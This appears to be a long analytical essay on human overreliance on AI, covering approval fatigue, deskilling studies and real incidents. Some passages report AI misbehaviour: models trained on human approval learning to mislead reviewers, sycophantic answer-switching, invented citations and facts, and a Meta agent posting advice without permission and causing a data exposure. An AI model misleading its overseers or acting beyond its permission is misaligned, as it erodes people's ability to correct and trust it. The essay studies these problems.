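This worker has no automation bias and knows exactly how good the AI is, so training him to trust it less would not help. Huang and colleagues also show that a small difference in ability can move a worker from doing everything by hand to delegating everything. A better AI can make some workers less valuable to their employer, because they delegate more and check less. These results come from a model, and we would need data to know how often real workplaces resemble it.

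### Errors that many users share

Two bookkeepers who make independent mistakes may notice each other's, but if they use the same language model, both may get the same wrong answer. Ibrahim and colleagues warn that when many organisations buy the same AI system, shared weaknesses can turn a single flaw into a widespread failure. Their example is a financial market in which several systems misread the same news and all sell at once.

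A check is also worth more when many users share the same error. With the better model, a check saved one bookkeeper $10 on average and cost $20. Suppose 100 bookkeepers ask the same question and would all act on the same answer. If the first to check it tells the others about any error, the check saves the group $1,000 on average. No individual bookkeeper has a financial reason to make the check, but a professional association or the model's developer might. The conclusion that nobody should check the better model's answers therefore holds only if each error affects a single user.

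### Rare errors and users who cannot spot them

Ibrahim and colleagues raise another objection to relying on better models. As a model improves, its output becomes more convincing, so its remaining errors become harder to detect. In terms of the rule, $d$ falls along with $e$.

This is a problem for anyone who counts on human oversight, but it does not show that users should check more. If the bookkeeper's chance of catching an error falls from 50% to 10% as the error rate falls from 2% to 0.2%, a check saves only $2 on average and is an even worse use of $20. Her average loss from missed errors also falls, from $100 per answer with the older model to $18 with the better one. But she can no longer claim that her review makes the answers much safer. If $18 per answer is still too much, she needs a better check, or someone has to limit the damage that an error can do.

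For someone without expertise, $d$ may be close to zero from the start. *When the Machine Is Usually Right*, an opinion essay by Stein that credits three AI tools as co-authors, describes an office worker who asks an AI assistant whether a contract clause is enforceable, skims the answer and acts on it. Stein argues that such users don't know what a good answer would look like and may never find out if the one they got was wrong. He offers no new data, but the point follows from the rule, since a check that cannot catch errors has no benefit.

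People with little expertise still need to check a model's answers, usually by consulting another person or an official source. A tenant who rereads a chatbot's answer about her $2,000 deposit will learn almost nothing, but if she phones an advice line, she might have an 80% chance of catching an error. At an error rate of 10%, the call saves her $160 on average, which is well worth half an hour.

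She can also decide not to act. Using an unchecked answer makes sense only if the expected benefit is greater than the expected loss, $eL$. If it isn't, and she has no good way to check the answer, she should leave the question open. People almost stopped doing this when Marcoccia and colleagues gave them access to AI.

### Learning the error rate

The rule is only as reliable as the user's estimate of $e$, and users who get no feedback have little basis for one. A few weeks without a visible mistake are weak evidence that the error rate is low. In principle, the bookkeeper could learn the rate by checking answers. With the full loss at stake, she needs to know whether it is below 0.4%. To be 95% confident that it is, she would have to check about 750 answers and find no errors if her check were perfect, or about 1,500 if it caught only half of the errors.

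A testing organisation or a large employer could check that many answers to questions like the bookkeeper's. Deferring to the model is therefore much easier to justify when someone has measured its accuracy on the task. Without such a measurement, a user may be right to skip the check, but she is relying on luck as well as judgement.

### How researchers measure reliance

The share of a model's answers that people accept is a poor measure of overreliance, because following good advice is sensible. Someone who accepts 98% of the answers may be careless, or may be using a model that is right 98% of the time. Marcoccia and colleagues call this problem a central obstacle to studying overreliance, so they chose questions that their model would get wrong.

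Researchers use several measures, which Ibrahim and colleagues review:

- Agreement is the share of cases in which a person's final answer matches the AI's. It includes cases in which the person would have given that answer anyway.
- Switch fraction is how often people abandon their first answer for the AI's.
- Weight of advice is how far a person moves towards the AI's answer on a numerical scale. Someone who first estimates 100, sees advice of 200 and settles on 150 has moved halfway, a weight of 0.5.

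None of these distinguishes following good advice from following bad advice. Schemmer and colleagues proposed a pair of ratios that do. People answer a question, see the AI's advice and then give a final answer. The researchers discard every case in which the first answer matched the advice, because, as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) also notes, nobody can tell from such a case whether the person relied on the AI. They then calculate

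$$\text{RAIR} = \frac{\text{cases in which the person switched to the AI's right answer}}{\text{cases in which the person was wrong at first and the AI was right}}$$

$$\text{RSR} = \frac{\text{cases in which the person kept their own right answer}}{\text{cases in which the person was right at first and the AI was wrong}}$$

RAIR stands for "relative AI reliance" and RSR for "relative self-reliance". A low RAIR means people reject good advice, and a low RSR means they give up right answers for wrong ones. A person who could always tell good advice from bad would score 1 on both.

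Schemmer and colleagues measured these ratios in 200 online participants who judged whether hotel reviews were fake. Participants who saw the AI's verdict without an explanation had an RSR of 72% and an RAIR of 30%. They kept most of their right answers, but also most of their wrong ones. Overreliance is therefore not universal, even among people with no special expertise.

A high RSR can conceal a large loss of accuracy. Suppose a person would get 60 of 100 questions right alone, a model gets 90 right, and their errors are independent. Both are right on 54 questions and both are wrong on 4. Only the person is right on 6, and only the model is right on the remaining 36.

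| What the person does | RAIR | RSR | Right answers out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always keeps their own answer | 0% | 100% | 60 |
| Behaves like the hotel-review participants | 30% | 72% | 69 |
| Always follows the model | 100% | 0% | 90 |

The person who always follows the model has the worst possible RSR but gets the most answers right. Someone with an RSR of 72% would need an RAIR above 88% to do better. Schemmer and colleagues define reliance as appropriate only if the person and the AI together outperform either one alone. Under that definition, always following a superior model is never appropriate, even when its errors are impossible to spot and nobody could do better. They intend the definition for tasks where at least some errors are recognisable, but a user may not know whether her task is one of them.

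Both ratios require the user to give an answer before seeing the advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 studies of appropriate reliance, 20 of which used a procedure with separate steps, typically an answer before the advice and another after it. Chatbot users rarely work this way. The tenant asks about her deposit because she has no answer of her own, so she was neither right nor wrong at first, and her case doesn't belong in either ratio. If every user were like her, both ratios would be undefined, because each would divide zero by zero.

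Researchers could ask participants to guess before they see the chatbot's reply, but that might change the behavior the study is meant to measure. People who have already answered can compare the reply with their own answer, which they may have a reason to defend. The study may therefore make people look more independent than they are at home.

Shaw and Nave, and Cusacovich and colleagues, both avoided this problem by comparing answers given with and without AI advice. Researchers can use this comparison to estimate how many errors the AI caused across a group, but they can't identify which individuals would have been right without it.

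For tasks with no single right answer, Ibrahim and colleagues suggest judging reliance by its outcome. Reliance is appropriate if the user reaches her goal and excessive if she doesn't. This makes overreliance partly a matter of luck. The bookkeeper who sensibly skips a $20 check on the better model will still accept two wrong answers in every 1,000, and she would count as overreliant both times.

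Ibrahim and colleagues also recommend tracking whether users open sources or ask follow-up questions. This is closer to what the rule requires, particularly if researchers vary the stakes, the error rate and the effort needed to check. A user who checks the answer to a tax question but not a film title is relying on the model sensibly, even if she accepts both answers. A user who checks neither, or checks both equally, is not adjusting to how serious a mistake would be.

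## How repeated approval and lost practice weaken the reviewer

A reviewer's chance of catching an error can fall as they keep reviewing, although the rule for when to check an answer holds that chance constant. Within a single session, people who approve one action after another may stop reading them. Over months or years, people who review work they no longer do themselves may lose the skill to judge it, and newcomers may never acquire that skill.

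### Approval fatigue

A coding agent writes programs and runs commands on its user's computer. It may show the user a command and wait for permission before running it, which can happen dozens or even hundreds of times a day. Mitchell and colleagues call the result "approval fatigue", in which users keep approving the prompts but stop paying close attention to them.

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval.

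Neither figure measures how well people review, since most commands are probably safe and deserve approval, and users may reject a plan because they want something different rather than because they have spotted a danger. The settings users choose are better evidence. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule letting some commands run without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts switched off.

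To see how people respond to a dangerous command, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. They worked on coding tasks in a test environment and knew someone was evaluating them, but not why. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

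Fatigue can explain the fall from 17% to 5%, but not why about 83% of testers approved the dangerous command even early on. They may have brought the habit of clicking "approve" from their ordinary work, or they may not have cared much about a test environment that contained nothing of theirs. A developer protecting her employer's customer database would have more reason to read each command.

Each tester saw only one planted command, so the decline comes from comparing different people. Those who got through 50 prompts may have been the fastest clickers from the start. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it was deciding whether to drop the prompts, and an agent that interrupts its users less can do more work. Still, the failure rate was so high that even if working developers caught dangerous commands three times as often as these testers, they would approve about 59% of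 them.

### When software does the approving

Anthropic's classifier, which reviews each action before it runs, blocked 89% of the same commands. In August 2026, the company made it the default for new sessions on most of its individual and team plans. If the classifier replaces the person who clicked "approve", it is unclear what human oversight remains.

Users still choose whether to turn on the check, and they can add rules about what the agent must never do. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer way to proceed or asks the user. If it can't make progress after three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, it goes back to asking for permission. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

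Users therefore keep what Sterz and colleagues call causal power, but they have less epistemic access because they no longer see each command before it runs. If the classifier lets a dangerous command through, nobody reviews it until it has done damage. Most of the protection now comes from software, and it would be misleading to count that as human oversight.

In Anthropic's experiment, keeping the human reviewers alongside the classifier would have made little difference. The classifier missed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the reviewers stopped only six of those, which would have raised the share blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%. The reviewers stopped 5% of the commands the classifier missed, compared with 15% of those it caught. A reviewer who saw only a few important actions and had time to study them might do much better, but the experiment did not test that.

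Somebody also has to notice if the classifier stops working properly. That is a much older problem.

### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

In the early 1980s, computers were taking over the control of industrial plants, and operators who had once run the machinery by hand mostly watched it. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) pointed out that engineers often automated a process because they considered its operators unreliable, then left those operators the tasks they couldn't work out how to automate. These tasks were usually watching the system and taking over when it failed, and automation made both harder.

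An experienced operator moves a process smoothly to a new level with few adjustments, while an inexperienced one overcorrects and makes it swing back and forth around the target. Skills deteriorate without use, so an expert who has spent years monitoring the process may handle the controls like a beginner. She will also take over only when something has gone wrong and the job demands more skill than usual.

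An operator taking over also needs to know what the process is currently doing. Bainbridge noted that operators who controlled plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who has to take over suddenly has no time for this. A programmer is in a similar position if her agent has changed forty files and asks her to approve a change to another.

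Bainbridge cited research showing that after about half an hour, even highly motivated people cannot keep monitoring a display on which very little happens. Some plants tried to keep operators alert by making them write down readings, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are, and clicking "approve" is even weaker evidence of attention than writing down a reading.

Bainbridge also saw a contradiction in asking a person to check a computer that the company had installed because it made better decisions. The operator could not follow the computer's calculations as they happened, and could at most judge whether its decisions seemed acceptable. She called this "an impossible task". The task is more manageable when checking an answer is easier than producing it. A lawyer may not find the right precedent as fast as a language model, but she can look up the case it cites and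 see whether it exists.

Bainbridge's last irony was that the most successful systems may require the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice. She also warned that the first people to monitor automated plants were relying on skills from their years of manual work, and that their successors would not have that experience.

### Endoscopists on days without AI

The most direct evidence that experts lose skill comes from image-recognition software, not language models. During a colonoscopy, a doctor guides a camera through the bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems mark suspicious spots on the screen. Hospitals judge these doctors partly by their adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which they find at least one adenoma.

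*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) reports on four Polish centres that introduced AI software for colonoscopy in late 2021. From then on, the centres used the software on some days and not on others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. All 19 endoscopists had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and their average experience was 27.6 years.

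Before AI was introduced, they found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterwards, on days when the software was off, they found adenomas in 145 of 648 (22.4%). The difference was 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and it remained after adjustment for age and sex.

Budzyń and colleagues suggest that endoscopists who get used to the software become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they work without it. That would be closer to complacency than to forgetting how to find an adenoma, which doctors with decades of experience would be unlikely to do in three months.

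AI may not have caused the fall. The study had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI. The centres also became busier, performing 795 colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in the second, including those with AI. Poland had suspended its screening programme, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. Busier doctors may have spent less time looking, but the researchers had no data on how long each examination took. Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) quotes Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, who warned against concluding that AI alone caused the fall.

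Even with AI, the endoscopists found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, below the original 28.4%, though that difference could be chance. The doctors may have become less attentive, with the software only partly making up for it, or a change in patients or workload may have lowered detection on all days. The number of advanced adenomas found, which carry a greater risk of cancer, stayed almost the same, at 0.062 per colonoscopy before and 0.063 after. The drop in detection may therefore have involved mostly less dangerous growths.

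A Norwegian trial tested what happens when doctors stop using AI altogether. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. They counted how often the doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more. Mori had also worked on the Polish study.

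| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it, but neither group's detection rate after AI was withdrawn differed significantly from its rate before AI was introduced. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish doctors did worse because they were still using AI on other days, and that such an effect may fade once the software is gone.

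The trial is better evidence about the experienced doctors than about the beginners. Three beginners performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. The beginners' last phase came an average of about 17 months after their first, so they should have improved with practice. That improvement could have hidden some harm from AI.

Other studies are also reassuring. Pedersen and colleagues cite three years of research by Okumura and colleagues, in which doctors' detection without AI did not decline after they began using it. An editorial on that research, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, called it "a reassuring signal". *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that trainees who learned with AI later did better on quality measures when working independently, though the study covered only six endoscopists.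 In his review of clinical reasoning, Sánchez found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study.

Taken together, the colonoscopy studies give little reason to think that experts permanently lose their skill after a few months with AI, but they don't show what happens after ten years. An endoscopist using AI still steers the camera and examines the bowel herself, so she gets far more practice than a programmer whose agent writes all the code.

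### Programmers who learn with AI

Bainbridge's worry about the next generation is easier to test, because researchers can watch people learn something new. For *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 programmers who used Python regularly but had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. Each had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio. Half, chosen at random, had an assistant based on GPT-4o that could write the correct code for both tasks. Afterwards, everyone took a quiz without AI.

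The programmers with the assistant scored an average of 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz, or about 15% of the available points. Anthropic, where Tamkin works, reports a slightly larger gap, with averages of 50% with AI and 67% without. The assistant saved about two minutes on average, a difference that could easily be due to chance, although four of the 26 programmers without it ran out of time on the second task.

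The gap was largest on questions about finding and diagnosing errors in code, the skill a reviewer needs most. Programmers without the assistant ran into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them on their own. Shen and Tamkin think this is how these programmers learned.

The researchers also watched the screen recordings and sorted the programmers who had the assistant by how they used it.

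| How they used the assistant | Programmers | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with questions, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly fix or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
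| Had it write code, then asked about that code | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

The programmers who asked only about concepts took about as long as those who ended up handing the coding to the assistant, but scored almost twice as high. Those who relied on the assistant to find their mistakes learned the least and took the longest. The groups were small, and nobody assigned people to them. Weaker programmers may have needed more help with their mistakes, and people who wanted to understand Trio would have asked more questions and learned more anyway.

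The randomised comparison is stronger evidence, but it covers at most 35 minutes of learning and a quiz taken immediately afterwards. Programmers who use Trio every day for a year might catch up, with or without AI. The assistant was a chatbot, so people had to think about what to ask. Shen and Tamkin expect people to learn even less when they use an agent that does the work without being asked each question. If they are right, a company that hands its routine programming to agents would need another way to train the people who will review it.

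### "Oversight degrades the overseer"

Mitchell and colleagues combine fatigue and lost skill in one argument. Nobody can test every sequence of actions an agent might take, so someone, usually the user, has to supervise it as it runs. She also has her own work to finish, and the agent produces plans, commands and explanations faster than she can read them, so she starts taking shortcuts. Experienced developers, for example, treat an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it will do, and assume that code is correct if it passes its tests.

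Mitchell and colleagues conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". As a reviewer intervenes less, she loses track of what the agent is doing and gets less practice at the work itself. When something unusual goes wrong, she is poorly prepared to deal with it.

Each step of the argument has some support, but the slogan is stronger than the evidence supports. Much of the cited research concerns people who use AI to do a task, such as writing an essay, rather than supervise it. The argument also relies on developers' own accounts of how tedious the job has become. A direct test would follow the same supervisors for months, measure how many planted errors they catch, and compare them with a group that keeps doing the work by hand.

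The argument also combines problems that may last for very different lengths of time. A reviewer who has stopped reading after 50 prompts may be alert again the next morning, and the Norwegian trial suggests that some effects of working with AI disappear once people stop using it. A programmer who never learned to find errors has a more lasting problem.

One of the three objections Mitchell and colleagues answer is that the effects are modest and people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent asks the user to authorise actions within a long plan already under way. They add that agents are improving faster than researchers can study their effects on people. Anthropic's figures on settings give another reason to doubt the objection, since many users have responded to permission prompts by turning them off.

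Clearer explanations and better records of what an agent did would help, as Mitchell and colleagues agree, but they may not solve the problem. A tired or unskilled reviewer may be unable to use an explanation, and explanations can be wrong or increase misplaced trust, as He and colleagues found with loan decisions. Better software also can't help if an employer gives the job to someone without the necessary expertise, or makes her do it for too long.

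The last objection is that well-aligned systems will not need supervision. Mitchell and colleagues respond that this depends on advances nobody has yet demonstrated, while laws and safety policies require oversight now. They also argue that an agent flexible enough to serve people with conflicting needs will always make some mistakes.

They are concerned about whether the people who remain responsible can still do the job. They do not insist that a person approve every action, and their proposals include automatic checks for anything that doesn't require judgement, so they disagree less with Anthropic's change than the slogan suggests.

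### When approvals become training data

Careless approval could also change the models. Developers train language models partly on human feedback, and some evaluate agents by how often users approve their work. If reviewers approve whatever looks fluent, training will favour fluent work whether or not it is correct. That makes the next model's mistakes harder to notice, so reviewers approve even more of them. Mitchell and colleagues describe this as a potential feedback loop and stress that it can arise without any developer intending it.

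Anthropic's experiment can illustrate how quickly the useful signal could disappear. Suppose a developer rewards an agent with one point for each command that a user approves. If users approve a share $a_s$ of safe commands and $a_d$ of dangerous ones, the agent's average advantage from proposing a safe command is

$$a_s - a_d$$

Early in a session, the testers approved about 83% of dangerous commands. After 50 prompts, they approved about 95%. If users approved 97% of safe commands throughout and an agent earned one point per approval, a safe command would earn about 0.14 points more than a dangerous one early on, but only about 0.02 more after 50 prompts. A reassuring description that raised the approval rate by three percentage points would then gain the agent more than being safe would. Anthropic does not describe training its agent this way, and a developer could avoid the problem by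 rewarding results that it has checked independently.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tried to observe the effect in small models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers usually train a second program to imitate people's ratings and then adjust the language model to score well with it. The models answered questions about long passages and argued for their answers, and in a separate task they wrote short programs. For the programs, the researchers replaced human ratings with a check of whether the code passed the two easiest tests.

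People then judged the models' work from before and after this training, with three minutes for each answer and ten for each program. They approved 6 to 9 percentage points more of the trained models' answers and 14 points more of their programs, but the work was barely more accurate. In one version of the reading task, the share of wrong answers people accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1%. The trained models selected or invented evidence for wrong answers and wrote programs that were harder to read.

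Those results are now in doubt because Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, found major bugs in the code that made the training unrealistic and especially easy to exploit. When they corrected one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claim. They do not dispute that training on human approval gives models an incentive to mislead people, but the experiment by Wen and colleagues is no longer good evidence of how strong that incentive is.

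*Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), a later study of larger models, reports that asking "Are you sure?" changed between 4% and 11% of answers. The researchers suggest that models have learned from human feedback to treat a challenge as a sign that they were wrong, but this is a guess, since they could not examine the models' internal workings. If it is right, a reviewer who wrongly doubts a good answer may cause the model to change it, and she may then take the change as confirmation that she had caught an error.

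That study did not test whether careless approvals make later models worse. Sharma and colleagues came closer to testing this. They found that choosing the replies a preference model scored highest hardly changed how many replies were disempowering. This is mildly reassuring, but they used a single round of selection, and the feedback loop would develop over several generations of models.

Developers are also replacing some human feedback with ratings from other models. Careless human approvals then have less influence on training, which weakens the feedback loop. But Mitchell and colleagues point out that human feedback also becomes less able to correct what the models learn.

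## Cases in which a check would have prevented the harm

Anthropic's testers lost nothing when they approved a dangerous command. Outside the laboratory, people who acted on a language model's output have cost others their research grants, exposed confidential data and poisoned themselves. Four questions help to work out what went wrong in such a case:

1. What did the model output?
2. Who could have checked it before anyone acted on it?
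3. What would the check have cost?
4. Would it have prevented the harm?

The last question, whether a check would have prevented the harm, is the hardest to answer because people may go ahead even after discovering an error, or may have reasons for acting besides the false statement. Both complications arise in the best-documented case, the cancellation of American humanities grants in 2025.

### The humanities grants

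The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) is a US federal agency that pays for research, archives, museum exhibitions and documentaries. Outside experts review each application, then the agency's staff, an advisory council and finally the chair consider it. The agency rarely cancels a grant. Adam Wolfson, who had worked there for about two decades, could recall only "a couple" of cancellations, and those recipients had broken the terms of their grants. In early April 2025, the government cancelled more than 1,400 grants, worth over $100 million, in three days.

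Scholars and their associations sued. Judge Colleen McMahon, in *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), reconstructed the process from emails, spreadsheets and sworn testimony. Presidential orders in January 2025 had told agencies to end grants connected to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), environmental justice and "gender ideology". In response, NEH staff rated grants awarded since January 2021 as high, medium, low or not applicable. In March, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh arrived to continue the review. They were employees of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting body in the Executive Office of the President. Both were in their twenties, and neither had previously worked in government, administered grants or assessed humanities projects.

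Fox gave ChatGPT the short descriptions of the grants that staff had marked "not applicable" and asked of each one, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He told it to "respond factually in less than 120 characters" and to begin with "Yes" or "No" before a brief explanation. He did not define DEI, and he later admitted that he was unsure how ChatGPT interpreted the term. Neither he nor Cavanaugh read the grant applications.

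ChatGPT answered "Yes" for all of these projects:

| Project | ChatGPT's reason, in brief |
|---|---|
| Digitising radio broadcasts of Boston Pops concerts, 1958–1979 | Shares valuable cultural heritage |
| Restoring a Dutch colonial house in Albany, New York | Celebrates Dutch colonial architecture and culture |
| Publishing the surviving inscribed laws of classical Rome | Helps people understand Roman history and law |
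| A history of plastics in American cities | Describes the plastics industry's influence on city officials |
| A documentary about the Colfax Massacre | Explores an event that affected Black civil rights |
| Discussions about Chinese American war veterans | Recognises those veterans' contributions |

A similar programme for veterans in West Texas got a "No", on the ground that it "focuses on veterans".

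Some of these answers are wrong under any usual meaning of DEI. Others are accurate enough, since the words "at all" cover even a slight connection. But a slight connection to DEI is a poor test of whether a government should withdraw money it has already promised, so a reviewer would have had to check the question as well as the answers.

Several people could have made the check. Fox and Cavanaugh had the project descriptions, and the agency had staff who knew how to assess the projects. Michael McDonald, the acting chair, received the list with ChatGPT's reasons, although nobody told him that ChatGPT had written them. He still noticed the problem, and on April 1 he wrote to Fox that where the stated reason made clear that a project had no DEI component, there was "no justification for canceling the project's funding". He later testified that the reason given for cancelling a project to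 digitise books with movable flaps "mischaracterizes the grant".

Reading a grant's description and the reason beside it takes perhaps ten minutes. DOGE labelled 1,057 of the cancelled grants as DEI, so one person could have reviewed them in about 176 hours, or a little over four working weeks. The average grant was worth roughly $70,000. If a reviewer's time costs $100 an hour and a review catches half of the errors, reviewing costs less than the losses it prevents as long as more than about one answer in 2,000 is wrong. This counts the recipient's whole loss as harm, whereas the government counted the money as saved. Fox and Cavanaugh bore none of the loss, and Cavanaugh testified that DOGE tried to act quickly so that government employees could not drag their feet.

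### Blind trust or a wanted result

If Fox and Cavanaugh believed ChatGPT's answers, this was blind trust on a large scale. But they may have already decided to cancel the grants and wanted reasons, in which case the accuracy of the answers hardly mattered to them.

There is good evidence that they accepted ChatGPT's answers unread. Fox copied its reasons word for word into his lists. He called the answers an "intermediary step", but McMahon found that the government could not point to any case in which he had reviewed a reason, disagreed with it and kept the grant. The reason given for the Boston Pops recordings suggests the same. Someone trying to build a convincing pretext would have removed it, so it seems that nobody read it or cared what it said.

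Other evidence suggests that the decision came first. Before he met the agency's leaders, Fox had searched the grant descriptions for words such as "gay", "tribal", "immigrants" and "melting pot", and had made lists called "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants". He then used ChatGPT to review the grants that staff had found no reason to flag. He testified that he was looking for more grants to put "on the road to termination". McDonald understood the aim to be "a clean slate", with as few grants as possible left from the Biden administration.

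The most useful evidence that DOGE was not deferring to ChatGPT is that it cancelled more than 300 grants that carried no DEI label. If it had been deferring, a "No" would have protected a grant. McMahon concluded that DOGE cancelled these grants because the Biden administration had awarded them. Only about 40 grants from those years survived. When McDonald asked DOGE to spare the projects with no DEI component, Fox and Cavanaugh refused.

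ChatGPT's answers may still have mattered in some cases, since McMahon describes the West Texas veterans' project as not marked for termination. Running the same prompt on the 40 surviving grants would test this directly. If ChatGPT answered "Yes" for many of them, its answers cannot have determined which grants survived. There is already a hint of this, as the survivors included a project on a Jewish federation's records even though DOGE had cancelled other projects because they concerned Jewish writers or Jewish women. McDonald could not explain why that one was kept.

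On balance, the evidence fits people choosing a tool to get the result they wanted better than it fits blind trust. The people who wanted the grants gone were also careless and did not read the reasons they were giving, which made the result more absurd.

This makes it doubtful that checking ChatGPT's answers would have prevented much of the harm. Asked under oath about the Colfax Massacre documentary, Fox agreed that it was DEI because it was "focused on a singular race", so he would presumably have approved ChatGPT's answer if he had checked it in 2025. He had the power to spare a grant but lacked what Sterz and colleagues call fitting intentions. McDonald knew enough to see the errors, but he had no power to correct them and conceded "It's your decision" in the same email in which he objected. DOGE then sent out the termination notices under McDonald's name.

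A careful reader could have removed the DEI label from the grants for the Boston Pops recordings and the Roman laws. But DOGE might still have cancelled them because they dated from the Biden years, which it treated as enough reason to cancel hundreds of others.

### The government's own classifications

In court, the government suggested that any viewpoint discrimination was attributable to ChatGPT. McMahon rejected this because DOGE had selected the tool, written the prompt and adopted the answers, making ChatGPT "the Government's chosen instrument". She held that when the government adopts AI-generated classifications in its official actions, they are "the Government's own for constitutional purposes".

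She also considered the accuracy of ChatGPT's labels irrelevant, because the government cannot lawfully cancel a grant for its perceived viewpoint even if the label is correct.

On May 7, 2026, McMahon ruled that the cancellations violated constitutional guarantees of free speech and equal protection, and that DOGE had no legal authority to make them. She ordered the government to rescind the termination notices and barred it from reassigning the money on the basis of the cancellations, but did not order it to pay the grants immediately. The government appealed on July 6, and the case was still open in late August, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities*.

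The ruling makes officials responsible for an output they adopt. McMahon did not have to decide how much human review would have been enough, because she found no meaningful review.

### Invented citations in court filings

McMahon compared the government's defence to that of a lawyer who files citations invented by AI and then says, "It wasn't me; it was ChatGPT." Her court had dealt with the best-known example three years earlier. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), lawyers for a passenger suing an airline filed a brief that cited court decisions ChatGPT had made up. One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether a decision was real, and it said yes. Judge Kevin Castel fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000.

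The lawyers asked ChatGPT again instead of checking the decisions in a legal database, which would have taken a few minutes each. The airline's lawyers searched a database and could not find them.

Searching for the cited decisions would almost certainly have prevented the harm. A lawyer has no use for a decision that does not exist, and even someone who knows little about the subject can tell from a search whether it does. The lawyers also had every reason to want to know, since the other side was bound to read their brief. None of these conditions applied to the DEI labels.

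Checking is harder when a model cites a real decision for something the judge never held. A database search will confirm that the case exists, so the lawyer will discover the error only by reading the decision, which may take half an hour instead of two minutes.

Courts have kept finding invented citations since *Mata*. The legal researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a public database of such cases, which held several hundred by late 2025. McMahon observed that most sanctioned lawyers have accepted their punishment.

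### The football match that never happened

On November 6, 2025, the English football club Aston Villa played Maccabi Tel Aviv in Birmingham without the Israeli club's supporters. The authorities had barred them on the advice of a Safety Advisory Group, which included representatives of the city council and the police. Intelligence from West Midlands Police referred to an earlier match between Maccabi and West Ham United. Sky News' *Police chief apologises for 'erroneous' Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban evidence* (2026) reported that no such match had taken place.

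The claim came from Microsoft's Copilot, an AI assistant. According to Computing's *West Midlands police admit AI error*, Craig Guildford, then chief constable, acknowledged this in a letter to MPs, weeks after repeatedly telling Parliament that the force had not used AI.

Anyone who handled the report could have caught the error. The officer who used Copilot could have looked up the fixture, a senior officer could have asked where the claim came from, and other members of the advisory group could have searched for the match. Football results are public, so the check would have taken a minute or two. By contrast, checking a claim about how a foreign club's supporters behaved might require a call to a police force abroad.

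A search would have kept the fictitious match out of the report, but it might not have prevented the ban. That depends on how the group would have voted without the match. Sky News describes other disputes about the accuracy of the police intelligence, so the ban did not rest on the match alone.

The error caused a second kind of harm when Guildford gave Parliament a false account of where it came from. If the force had recorded the source of each claim, he could have answered correctly the first time MPs asked, even if nobody had caught the error before the match.

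The Independent Office for Police Conduct (2026), a police watchdog, opened an investigation in January. In August it announced that it was investigating the conduct of three officers, a member of staff and Guildford, who had by then left his post. Being under investigation does not mean that any of them did wrong.

### An agent's advice at Meta

The officer in the police case asked Copilot for information, but an engineer at Meta followed advice from an AI agent the engineer had not consulted. ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent* describes the incident, which The Information first reported in 2026. The engineer had posted a technical question on an internal forum. A colleague used an agent to analyse the question, and the agent posted a reply without permission.

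The engineer acted on the reply. For more than two hours, engineers could then access large amounts of company data, including sensitive user data, that they were not authorized to see. Meta confirmed the incident and rated it "Sev 1", its second-highest severity level.

Two people could have stopped the error. The colleague who ran the agent might have spotted it, but the agent posted the reply without giving the colleague a chance to review it. An approval prompt would have provided that chance, although people often click through such prompts. The engineer who had asked the question did not know the answer, and so was poorly placed to notice the error. Because the reply appeared on a staff forum, the engineer might also have assumed that somebody competent had already read it.

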